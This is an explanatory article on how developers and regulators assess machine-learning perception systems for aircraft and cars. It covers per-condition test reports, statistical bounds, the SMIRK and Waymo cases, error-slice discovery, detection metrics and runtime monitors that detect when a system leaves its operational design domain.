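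### Sharing data between similar cells

Developers can reduce the number of trials by pooling cells. Merging the runway camera's cells into 64 groups of 16 would cut the requirement from 3.07 million trials to 191,680. But a test with no misses in a group supports only a claim about the group's average miss rate. If the 16 cells count equally, one could have a miss rate of 16 in 1,000 and the other 15 a rate of zero, and the group's average would still be 1 in 1,000. Pooling can therefore hide a weak cell within a group's average, which is a smaller version of the problem that the per-condition report was meant to solve.

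A statistical model can share data between cells less crudely. In a logistic regression, for example, the developer assumes that each band raises or lowers the odds of a miss by a fixed factor, whatever the other bands are. With five attributes of four bands each, the developer then estimates 16 numbers instead of 1,024, and every trial on a wet runway helps estimate the effect of wetness in every cell.

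The model can underestimate the miss rate when conditions interact, as when a low sun causes glare on a wet runway. It multiplies the effect of the sun by the effect of the water, so if both effects are mild, it predicts a low miss rate for the combination. Adding a separate term for every pair of bands would allow the model to account for the glare, but it would require estimating 90 more numbers and would still leave out effects that need three conditions at once. Other models pull the estimates for sparsely tested cells towards the average of their neighbours. This usually improves the estimates, but it makes a cell with few trials and unusually poor performance look safer than it is.

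Pooling results across conditions is reasonable where developers have a physical reason to expect similar behaviour and have tested that assumption in some cells. Figures for the untested cells depend on the assumption, so the report should identify those cells.

### What learning theory can guarantee

Learning theory is one source of the generalisation bounds that EASA asks for. In slides on its early work, EASA called such a guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance. EASA and Daedalean had studied the subject in a ten-month project, Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), which ended in March 2020 and used a landing guidance system as its example. A second project examined visual traffic detection. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how the guarantees from the first project would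 fit into a safety assessment, alongside monitoring and filtering of the network's outputs.

A basic bound from learning theory has this form:

true error ≤ measured error + √((C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here *n* is the number of independent examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. *C* is a penalty for choice that grows with the number of networks the developer could have ended up with.

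If the developer tests one finished network on data that played no part in its selection, *C* is zero. Even then, reducing the added term to 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million examples, compared with 2,995 in the zero-miss calculation. The general bound is looser because it must hold for any true error rate, while the zero-miss calculation uses the fact that misses are rare.

If the developer compares 100 networks on the same test data and keeps the best, *C* is ln(100), and the zero-miss requirement rises from 2,995 trials to 7,598. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set without careful control can invalidate the guarantee.

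Bounds computed from the training data are much weaker, because training chooses among an enormous number of possible networks. In classical theory, *C* grows at least as fast as the number of weights. For a network with 7.5 million weights and 100,000 independent training images, setting *C* to the number of weights gives an added term of more than 600%. The bound is therefore uninformative, since no network can miss more than 100% of runways. Later bounds replace the number of weights with other measures, such as how far training moved the weights or how much the network can be compressed. These bounds can be far tighter, but for large vision networks they have generally remained well above the error rates developers measure on separate test data.

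All of these bounds also assume that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the examples. Cima and colleagues call checking this an "essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. Reporting by cell relaxes the assumption somewhat, because if an airline moves to rainier airports, the developer can recalculate the average from the existing cell results. But inputs within each cell must still come from the same distribution, so results from light rain at 9 km visibility may not apply to heavier rain at 6 km, even if both are in the same cell.

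Werner and colleagues note that no regulatory guidelines yet identify tools and methods that would meet EASA's learning assurance objectives. For a limit as strict as 1 in 1,000, a developer would do better to use separate test data and a bound suited to rare misses than to rely on a bound from training.

### The SMIRK pedestrian detector

Developers rarely publish a full safety case with results broken down by condition. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method with six stages, from setting the scope to deploying the model. The method produces 34 pieces of evidence linked by a structured argument.

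When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then rejects images that look unlike the training data, to prevent needless braking for objects such as cones. The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

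Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images, of which 202,712 contained a pedestrian. The recall figures below are calculated from their counts.

| Slice of the test data | Pedestrian images | Recall, network alone | Recall with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Less than 50 m away | 86,856 | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Touching the edge of the image | 1,031 | 84.0% | 78.1% |
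| Male | 67,609 | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Female | 67,569 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Children | 67,534 | 93.9% | 93.6% |

The filter cut false alarms within 80 m from 330 to 23, which the system needed to meet its limit. But the breakdown shows that the filter also raised the number of missed men from 54 to 2,600, while hardly changing the number of missed women. Within 50 m, misses rose from 165 to 2,927. This still met the requirement, which allowed a miss rate of 7% at that distance, so someone who saw only that the system passed would not have noticed the increase.

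SMIRK's filter also keeps rejecting an object after the first rejection, so a single error can cause a run of misses. The share of five-image windows with at least two misses rose from 0.13% to 2.3%, close to the permitted 3%.

The system missed children mostly at long distances. With the filter, recall for children was 99.4% within 80 m and 76% beyond it, where the performance requirements do not apply. But the 22% miss rate for people entering or leaving the image is more serious. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, yet this rate arguably breaks the one to perform as required in every situation in the ODD. A person at the edge may be fully visible a moment later, and whether that is soon enough depends on the car's speed.

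The dataset has far fewer independent samples than images. The pedestrian images come from 1,848 scripted runs, about 110 images per run, and show only three simulated figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. All 67,609 images in the "male" slice therefore show the same man, which makes them a sample of one for any claim about men in general. The filter may also have rejected him because of his work clothes, not his sex. Borg and colleagues kept all images from a video sequence together when they split the development data into training and validation sets, which guards against another effect of correlated frames.

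They also tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions was covered. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample, braking every time would support only the claim that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 11% of cases.

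More recent work adds real images and finer conditions, but not larger samples for each condition. Chigot and colleagues, for example, had only 200 real test images each for day and night. Finding every runway in 200 independent images would support a miss rate below about 1.5%. *Making the Discrete Continuous* uses a continuous brightness scale, which is another way to share data between neighbouring conditions but assumes that performance changes smoothly with light.

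### Miles driven as evidence

Another approach is to drive the whole vehicle and count crashes. The RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock studied this approach in 2016, when American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their calculation that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. This is the zero-failure formula with miles in place of images. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

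Showing an improvement takes much more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure as 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and cars that were 20% safer about 44. The difference of 11 is only slightly larger than the chance variation expected in a count of 44. The paper also criticises RAND and others for using a bell-shaped distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

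In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues raised a different objection, that nobody builds such a car without reason to believe it is safe. The useful question is therefore how much driving adds to that belief. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that the car's rate is 1 death per billion miles, and otherwise expects it to match human drivers. After 100 million miles without a death, the developer can be about 96% sure. This is far more encouraging than RAND's result, but the developer was already 90% sure at the start and has to justify that figure by other means, such as tests in each condition.

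Fleet data have since grown to the scale that Kalra and Paddock discussed. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers in the same areas (0.67 per million miles against 3.77) and 95% fewer with serious injury or death. It does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

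An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covers an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, close to Waymo's own figure. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68%. This reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample.

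Small samples can also make a system look safer than it is. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with about a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta result alone therefore doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The combined result is strong, with about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

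The overall reduction in injury crashes was 82%, but it varied by type of crash, from 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions and 93% for crashes with pedestrians to only 48% for front-to-rear collisions. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the front-to-rear figure includes cases in which another driver ran into the back of its car.

However, these categories are types of crash, not conditions in an ODD. Waymo's performance in rain at dusk can't be compared with that of human drivers, because the human mileage data are annual averages that Waymo cannot adjust even for time of day. The cities where Waymo operates also have no appreciable snow, so the 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in it.

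Most of Waymo's figures also pool software releases, because splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics. This requires the same kind of assumption as pooling cells. If the newest network is worse than its predecessors in one condition, the pooled figures will not show the decline until the new version has driven enough miles in that condition.

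## Whether results by condition satisfy a certifier

Suppose the runway camera's developer has collected enough independent trials, and the miss rate is below the limit in every cell. The developer submits the per-condition report and asks for approval on that basis. The argument has four premises:

1. The conditions listed in the ODD are the ones that affect the network's performance.
2. The test images in each cell represent what the camera will record in service.
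3. The detection score tracks the danger that the network's errors create.
4. Good results make separate evidence about requirements, data handling and implementation unnecessary.

A certifier who accepts all four has little reason to ask for more. But there is evidence against each, and every figure in the report could be accurate even if one of the four were false.

### Weaknesses outside the listed conditions

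A per-condition report can reveal a weakness only if someone listed the condition behind it. An error slice is a group of inputs that share some feature and on which a network does unusually badly. Slice discovery searches for such groups automatically. One method, *CB-SLICE* (2026), separates slices in which a network misjudges a feature from slices in which it recognises every feature but fails on a rare combination. Testing more cells can expose either kind, but only for features the developer has listed.

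Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025, *GH-ESD*) measured how much such a list can miss. They ran several networks on about 12,000 photographs and collected the false alarms and misses. Three computer-vision researchers sorted the detection errors into 21 kinds, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. They then compared two ways of rediscovering these kinds automatically. The first method assigned attributes to every object and searched for combinations with many errors, much as a per-condition report does. In the second, a language model proposed whole descriptions, and another model scored how well each object fitted them.

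The attribute search produced 3,666 candidate slices, which matched 71% of the known kinds of error, while the descriptions matched 90% with only 102 candidates. Attributes did worse partly because some failures depend on a relation between objects. An attribute can record that a bicycle is partly hidden, but not that a person is hiding it or that a dumpster looks like a truck. A runway camera might similarly mistake a taxiway for the runway beside it, and bands of visibility or sun position would not describe that resemblance.

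The 90% figure applies only to errors that experts had already found. To keep other errors from affecting the comparison, the researchers replaced the networks' outputs for all other objects with the correct answers, so the experiment contained no unknown kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a statistical search may miss a failure that is rare in the data.

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) started from a list of attributes like the one in an ODD. A model that matches images to text labelled each pedestrian by features such as age and clothing colour, and a program searched for weak slices, meaning conditions or pairs of conditions in which a detector performed poorly. On one set of driving recordings, a widely used type of detector missed about 5.7% of pedestrians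 overall, excluding the smallest ones. One slice held 14% of the pedestrians, and the detector missed 22% of them, so by these estimates the slice contained more than half of all the misses. Weak slices for this detector and a second network repeatedly involved hidden pedestrians, skin colour and clothing colour, which an ODD built from weather and road types would leave out.

Even when a condition is listed, its results can hide a weakness if the labels are wrong. In a test on photographs of celebrities, a classifier failed to recognise a person in 69% of the pictures of women wearing hats. The automatic labels put 7,393 pictures in that group, although only 2,947 belonged there, which lowered the apparent error rate to 38%. A statistical correction for labelling errors raised the estimate to 61%. For the runway camera, dry runways mislabelled as wet would make the network look better on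 wet runways than it is.

Some familiar ODD attributes may matter less than developers expect. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) examined which pedestrians six detectors missed in recordings from Boston and Singapore. For the three camera-based detectors, distance, apparent size and occlusion mattered most. The three detectors that used laser scanners depended more on whether the pedestrian was moving. Weather, time of day and location correlated only weakly with misses.

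However, a weak correlation does not make a condition safe to ignore. If a condition affected 2% of pedestrians and raised the miss rate from 40% to 60%, its correlation with misses would be only about 0.06. A developer who dropped weakly correlated attributes could therefore remove a rare condition that greatly increases the risk of a miss.

An unlisted attribute, such as reflective clothing, can affect whether a system detects a pedestrian. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that clothing meant to make people visible to drivers may hide them from automatic braking systems. Safety+Health describes the test, in which three car models approached a dummy at 25 mph in the dark and under two levels of street lighting. Two of the three hit it in most runs. The motoring organisation AAA found that high-visibility clothing helped some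 vehicles' systems avoid the pedestrian and made others lose the pedestrian completely, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. A developer therefore cannot assume that brighter clothing is easier to detect.

A developer can reasonably reply that an ODD does not need an entry for clothing if the tests in each cell include reflective jackets as often as they occur in service, because the cell's miss rate then already includes their effect. But a road worker who wears such a jacket every night could still face a far higher risk than the cell's average. The same problem occurs in medicine, where *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that overall scores had concealed performance differences of up to 20% on important groups of cases. The developer's argument also holds only if the test data represent service.

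### Differences between the tests and service

Suppose the tests establish a miss rate of *p* in some cell, but a share *q* of the inputs that fall in the cell during service are unlike anything the developer tested. The tests put no limit on the miss rate for that share, so the network might miss every runway in it. In the worst case:

miss rate in service = (1 − q)p + q

If *p* is 0.1% and *q* is 1%, the rate could reach about 1.1%, or 11 times the tested figure. More trials of the same kind would make the estimate of *p* more precise but would not change *q*.

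*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such a difference can be. The FAA-sponsored report concerns a small network that estimates an aircraft's sideways position and heading on the runway after touchdown. The network's creators trained versions of it on simulated images from different times of day and weather conditions, then tested each version on all of those conditions. The table gives the combined squared error in position and heading, so lower is better.

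| Training images | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

If an ODD had no attribute for light, the afternoon and night images could fall in the same cell. A developer who trained and tested the network only on afternoon images would report an error of 3.3. An airline that made half its landings at night with that network would get an average error of about 36. Training on all four sets reduces the night error to 15.7, but that is still more than four times the error in any other condition.

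Listing night as a condition would only partly solve the problem, because all 6,652 images in the night test show the same runway at one American airport, in one flight simulator. The night cell would also include runways with different lighting, and the results do not show how the network would perform on them.

Track tests and crash records also differ on how well automatic braking prevents pedestrian crashes at night. In AAA's tests, cars with automatic braking for pedestrians avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019. Earlier IIHS research on crashes found that such systems reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads. The crash research is older, and real crashes involve many speeds and situations that a test leaves out, so the difference between the two results does not directly measure how much performance drops from track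 to road. But a regulator who saw only the track result would expect a large benefit at night that the crash records had not yet shown.

Some drops in a detector's score between data sets overstate how much worse it performs. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that data sets often name and divide objects differently. If one set labels a cyclist as a person and another uses the label rider, a detector trained on the first will score badly on the second even when it finds every cyclist. A developer can dispute such a drop, and the certifier then needs both sets of labels to judge whether the network missed the objects or only named them differently.

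The usual way to reduce *q* is to test the network in places and seasons absent from its training data. Paul and colleagues would also keep the development data and the final test data logically separate, which prevents developers from tuning the network to the test. This separation does not help if both sets come from the same simulator and leave out the same kinds of runway.

### Detection scores and danger

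Recall counts all missed objects equally, but missing a parked car 80 m away is usually harmless, while missing a car about to cross the vehicle's path may cause a crash. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaches a junction and its perception system fails to detect one vehicle coming from the left. Over 28 images, a score that combines precision and recall stays between 0.76 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. A safety score that accounts for the approaching vehicle's distance falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The researchers chose this example to show the difference and report that the two kinds of score agree in most scenes.

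Scores for single images also ignore the order of the misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines a case in which the tracking software keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Five more consecutive misses lead to a crash with the stopped car ahead. Fourteen misses in 280 images make a miss rate of 5% in any order. The software keeps the stopped car in memory if the misses are spread out, but the automated car hits it if they are consecutive. Counting whole encounters distinguishes these cases.

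The same applies to false alarms. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates how hard a car would have to brake for an object that isn't there. In one example, the braking needed in any single image was moderate, between 0.2 and 1.6 m/s². But over the whole episode the car would have slowed by 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h, which a driver behind might not expect.

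Changing the measure can change which system looks better. SMIRK, for example, misses fewer pedestrians without its filter but raises fewer false alarms with it. In other comparisons, changing the measure alters the gap between systems but not their order. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) scored three image detectors using a safety measure that accounts for speed and distance. The results mostly followed the standard score, but in one data set, one detector did much worse on the safety measure, which widened the lead of another that was already ahead. In a rural scene, all three did better on the safety measure because the object they tended to miss was too far away to matter.

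Another approach is to measure how perception errors change the car's plans. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a score based on a neural network that plans the car's route. The score gives more weight to errors that change the plan. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied it to every entry in a public detection competition. The new score was only somewhat correlated with the standard one, and heavy traffic, higher speeds, bends and junctions affected the two differently.

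There is a good case for the ordinary scores, though. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared several measures with how well a simulated car drove using each detector. A measure based on changes to the car's plan had a correlation of 0.78 with driving quality and 0.77 with the number of collisions, but the standard detection scores correlated more strongly. The study used a single planner and a simple measure of driving quality, and according to its conclusion, other choices might give different results.

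This is good evidence that ordinary scores help engineers pick the better of two detectors, but a certifier must decide whether one detector is good enough. Scores can rank ten detectors correctly even if all ten miss a vehicle coming from the left. Developers who rely on a score therefore need to show how its values relate to collisions in their own vehicle. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) takes a step toward this by checking its safety score against the collision rate in simulated driving.

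### Results in place of other evidence

The case for approving a product on its performance has its most developed form in the Overarching Properties. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the FAA began this work in 2016 to find a minimum set of properties that would justify certifying any product that had them all. There are three:

- Intent means that the developers have correctly and completely defined what the product should do.
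- Correctness means that the product does what they defined, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond that definition causes no unacceptable harm.

An applicant can choose how to demonstrate each property, which suits neural networks because they fit DO-178C's tracing rules poorly. A team led by GE Aerospace researchers set out arguments of this kind in the FAA's *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023) and later tried them on a level D function. In 2026, Paul and colleagues applied them to the runway alignment network as part of a hypothetical level A system.

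That system has three cameras, each with its own network. A flight management computer combines their outputs and steers the aircraft through the autopilot. To show intent, engineers must justify the requirements and show that the development data suit the operating conditions. To show correctness, they need evidence about the training process, a separate dataset for the final tests, and results from both the trained network and its onboard version. To show innocuity, they must identify the ways the network could contribute to a hazard and reduce the risk from each.

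Per-condition results would supply only part of the evidence for correctness. The Overarching Properties give applicants more choice of method than DO-178C does, but they still require evidence about requirements, data and implementation, so they offer little support for approving a network on results alone.

Paul and colleagues count even an expected error as a failure condition if it could cause a hazard elsewhere in the system. The network cannot detect its own errors, so another part of the aircraft must. In their design, the flight management computer announces a failure when the three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles. A table of miss rates would not show whether this safeguard works.

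The safeguard can also fail if all three networks learned from the same images, because they may make the same mistake at night, leaving the computer with no disagreement to report. Paul and colleagues describe the redundancy as a simple illustration and list a network's failure probability among the open questions.

The *White Paper* argues that the properties are too abstract to serve as a complete method of compliance until someone refines them for a particular kind of system. NASA's explanation of them is not official guidance, and the 2026 report includes a notice that it is not FAA policy.

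*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* argues that an applicant can meet the existing objectives at level D. It does not argue that good test results should excuse the applicant from any of them, even though the case for relying on results might seem stronger for low-criticality functions.

Results by condition can reasonably replace some evidence about the training process, but not the records of how developers divided their data or the comparison between the trained and onboard versions of the model.

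### How authorities have responded

The FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace over its altitude adviser rested on more than test results, even though a failure would have only minor effects. EASA's 2022 certification condition also requires more than performance results, since it covers every applicable objective in the first Concept Paper. So does UN R185, which combines coverage of the ODD with a safety case and an audited safety management system. These cases don't show how a certifier would judge a detailed per-condition report for a camera. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

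### What the report would need to contain

A developer could strengthen each premise by adding evidence to the report. The table covers only the evidence that the four premises require. NASA (2024) has compiled a broader collection of the evidence needed for learned components in aircraft.

| Premise | Evidence to add | Example for the runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| The listed conditions are the ones that matter | A search for weak slices beyond the ODD's attributes, and checks of the labels | Review of every missed runway for shared features, such as a nearby taxiway |
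| The tests represent service | The origin of each cell's data, results from new places, and an estimate of how much of service the tests leave out | Recall at airports that supplied no training images |
| The score tracks the danger | Results by encounter, the longest runs of misses, and the effect of errors on the whole system | Time without a runway marking during each approach |
| The other evidence is sound | Derivation of the limits, records of how developers divided the data, and tests of the onboard version | Proof that no flight appears in both the training and test data |

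The argument in the last row includes the other evidence instead of relying on good results to make it unnecessary. The report then becomes a large part of a safety case.

Whether the revised argument succeeds depends on how rare failures have to be. Suppose pilots can tolerate a missed runway on 1 approach in 100, and tests have shown a miss rate of at most 0.5% on approaches like those tested. Approaches unlike those tested must then make up no more than about 0.5% of the total, because the network might miss the runway on all of them. To check this, the developer could install the camera with its display switched off and record normal flights. If 600 randomly chosen approaches included none unlike those tested, the developer could be 95% confident that the share was within that limit. If pilots could tolerate only 1 miss in 100,000 approaches, and half of that were again allowed for approaches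 unlike those tested, the developer would need 600,000 recorded approaches with none unlike those tested.

Both figures depend on a reviewer being able to recognise when an approach differs from the tests in a way that matters. Fog beyond the limit is easy to spot in a recording. A half-resurfaced runway in good weather is harder to recognise as a problem, because a reviewer who doesn't know that the colour causes the network to make errors may count the approach as ordinary.

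## Detecting departure from the domain during operation

An approval limited to an ODD works only if someone or something detects when the system leaves it. The runway camera's test results cover visibility down to 1 km. If a shower cuts visibility to 800 m during an approach, the network will still output boxes with confidence scores, but the per-condition report gives no miss rate for that visibility. An ODD monitor is a function that checks whether the system is still inside its ODD. Such a monitor solves only part of the problem, because a network can also fail inside the ODD, as it might on the half-resurfaced runway.

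### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors into three types:

- An ODD monitor compares measurable conditions, such as the aircraft's position or the reported visibility, with the limits in the ODD. Most ODD monitors apply fixed rules, so engineers can verify them much as they verify other software.
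- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. It might flag an image that is far brighter than almost all the training images.
- An output monitor looks for signs that the network's answer is wrong, either in the answer or in the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring.

The familiarity of an input does not determine whether the network's answer is correct. A network may find the runway in an image unlike any it trained on and miss it in an image that looks ordinary.

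The simplest output monitor rejects low-confidence answers. But *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitors for object detectors, notes that networks are sometimes confidently wrong, and that a missed object may leave no box and therefore no score to check. For the runway camera, an empty output is enough for a warning because every valid approach image contains a runway, but for a car it is often normal because many streets have no pedestrians. A wrong box can also look plausible. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), an error of more than two pixels in locating a runway's corners can shift the aircraft's calculated position by hundreds of metres.

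The three monitors can give different results for the same image. Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to runway images without changing the aircraft's recorded position. Their ODD monitor could check only position and attitude (the aircraft's tilt and heading), so it accepted foggy images taken from a permitted position. Their OOD monitor rejected 95% of the foggy images. The network still located the runway correctly in 71% of them, and a perfect output monitor would have accepted those. The ODD excluded fog, so the OOD monitor's rejections were formally correct, but the ODD monitor had no weather data to enforce that limit.

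The half-resurfaced runway could pass the first two monitors, which would leave only the output monitor with much chance of catching an error there.

### A comparison on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested all three types together. They trained a small, widely used detector on simulated images from Google Earth Studio. Their ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with standard markings, and an aircraft inside a "landing cone", which extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and 4° to either side. Of the 12,212 available training images, they used only the 64% taken from inside the cone. They tested the detector on 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data, including some images taken from outside the cone.

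The ODD monitor checked position and attitude against the cone. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and variety of pixel values, and flagged any value at the extremes of the training data. The output monitor compared the network's internal values for each box with those for correct boxes during training. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a false box. A box had to overlap the marked runway by 70%, which is stricter than the usual 50%.

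The first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images. The last is calculated from them.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Output | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

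(The starting figure of 20.2% is slightly too low to fit the detector's reported recall of 78.1%. Each image shows exactly one runway, so that recall implies errors in at least 21.9% of images.)

Together, the monitors caught almost half the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have removed errors amounting to about 8.2% of the test set, while the monitors removed 9.7%. The output monitor was the most selective, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

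The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor because it should reject an image from outside the cone even when the network's output is correct. The researchers also chose simple monitors to illustrate their classification. They conclude that these monitors make the function unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

A second experiment used test images damaged in five ways, each at three strengths. The table shows three of the 15 results and, for comparison, the result for the undamaged images.

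| Damage | Network's error rate | Share of errors the OOD monitor caught | Share of errors the output monitor caught | Images the OOD monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 27% | 95% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 16% | 19% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 6% | 100% |

In heavy fog and noise, the OOD monitor rejected so many images that it practically switched the function off. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such images are rare in practice. Frosted blur is more worrying, because it nearly doubled the network's errors while the OOD monitor rejected no more images than it did without the blur.

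Heavy noise quadrupled the network's errors and cut the share of them that the output monitor caught from 20% to 6%. The monitor depends on the network's internal values, so whatever disturbs the network can also disturb the monitor.

Valentin and colleagues propose a different check on the network's internal values. They broke these values down into 512 recurring patterns and separated those that follow the runway's structure from those that reflect appearance, such as haze or colour. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns to check whether the network has found enough of the runway to work from. It scored 0.96 on a measure of how well a monitor ranks bad inputs above good ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the test used an artificial data set, so the score does not show what share of the network's errors the monitor would catch in service.

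### Vision-language models as ODD sensors

The ODD monitor in the runway experiment failed in fog because it had no weather data. A road vehicle's monitor would have to check more conditions, since the ODD may include types of lane marking, road damage and many kinds of weather. Training a separate detector for each would take a lot of work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, general AI models that accept both images and text, could recognise such conditions without special training.

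The researchers collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, some of which came from the list in ISO 34503. GPT-4o identified 40% of the conditions correctly when given a plain list of them, and 73% when the researchers split the list among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for road signs, and asked each to reason step by step. The second method took about 24,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of instructions per image, which would be slow and expensive in a moving car.

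With those instructions, in the comparison of models, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 73% of the conditions, GPT-4o 72%, Llama 4 Maverick 67% and Molmo-72B 45%. Ünal and colleagues conclude that 73% is too low for a stand-alone sensor in a car, because an unrecognised condition could let the system operate where it is unsafe. They think the models could help check routes beforehand, when a person can correct mistakes.

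These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the test was easier than driving. The researchers chose images that showed each condition clearly, mostly in daylight, whereas a car may reach the edge of its ODD at dusk in heavy rain. Each image also had only one correct label, so the test could not measure false alarms. On a second set of street photographs with broader categories, GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled elements, but 18% of its reports were wrong.

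### When two failure rates can be multiplied

Suppose the runway network misses the runway on 1 approach in 1,000, and its monitor overlooks 1 miss in 100. The chance of a miss without an alarm is then 1 in 100,000:

P(miss and no alarm) = P(miss) × P(no alarm, given a miss)

This holds only if the second figure was measured on the network's actual misses. A finding that the monitor flags 99% of artificially damaged images, or 99% of images from outside the ODD, does not belong in the formula, because those test sets include images that the network handles correctly and leave out ordinary images on which it fails.

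Mist can make the calculation wrong even when both figures are accurate on average or in clear air. Suppose 1% of approaches take place in mist that the ODD allows. The mist makes the runway harder for the network to find and hides the details that the monitor uses, so the network misses 1 runway in 20 and the monitor overlooks half of those misses. In clear air, the monitor overlooks only 1 miss in 100.

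| Approaches | Number | Misses | Misses without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In mist | 10,000 | 500 | 250 |
| In clear air | 990,000 | 500 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 255 |

The network still misses 1 runway in 1,000 overall, but it misses about 1 in 3,900 without an alarm, roughly 25 times the calculated rate. A developer can avoid this error by measuring the monitor's performance separately in mist, or by adding a source that does not depend on the camera, such as the airport's visibility report.

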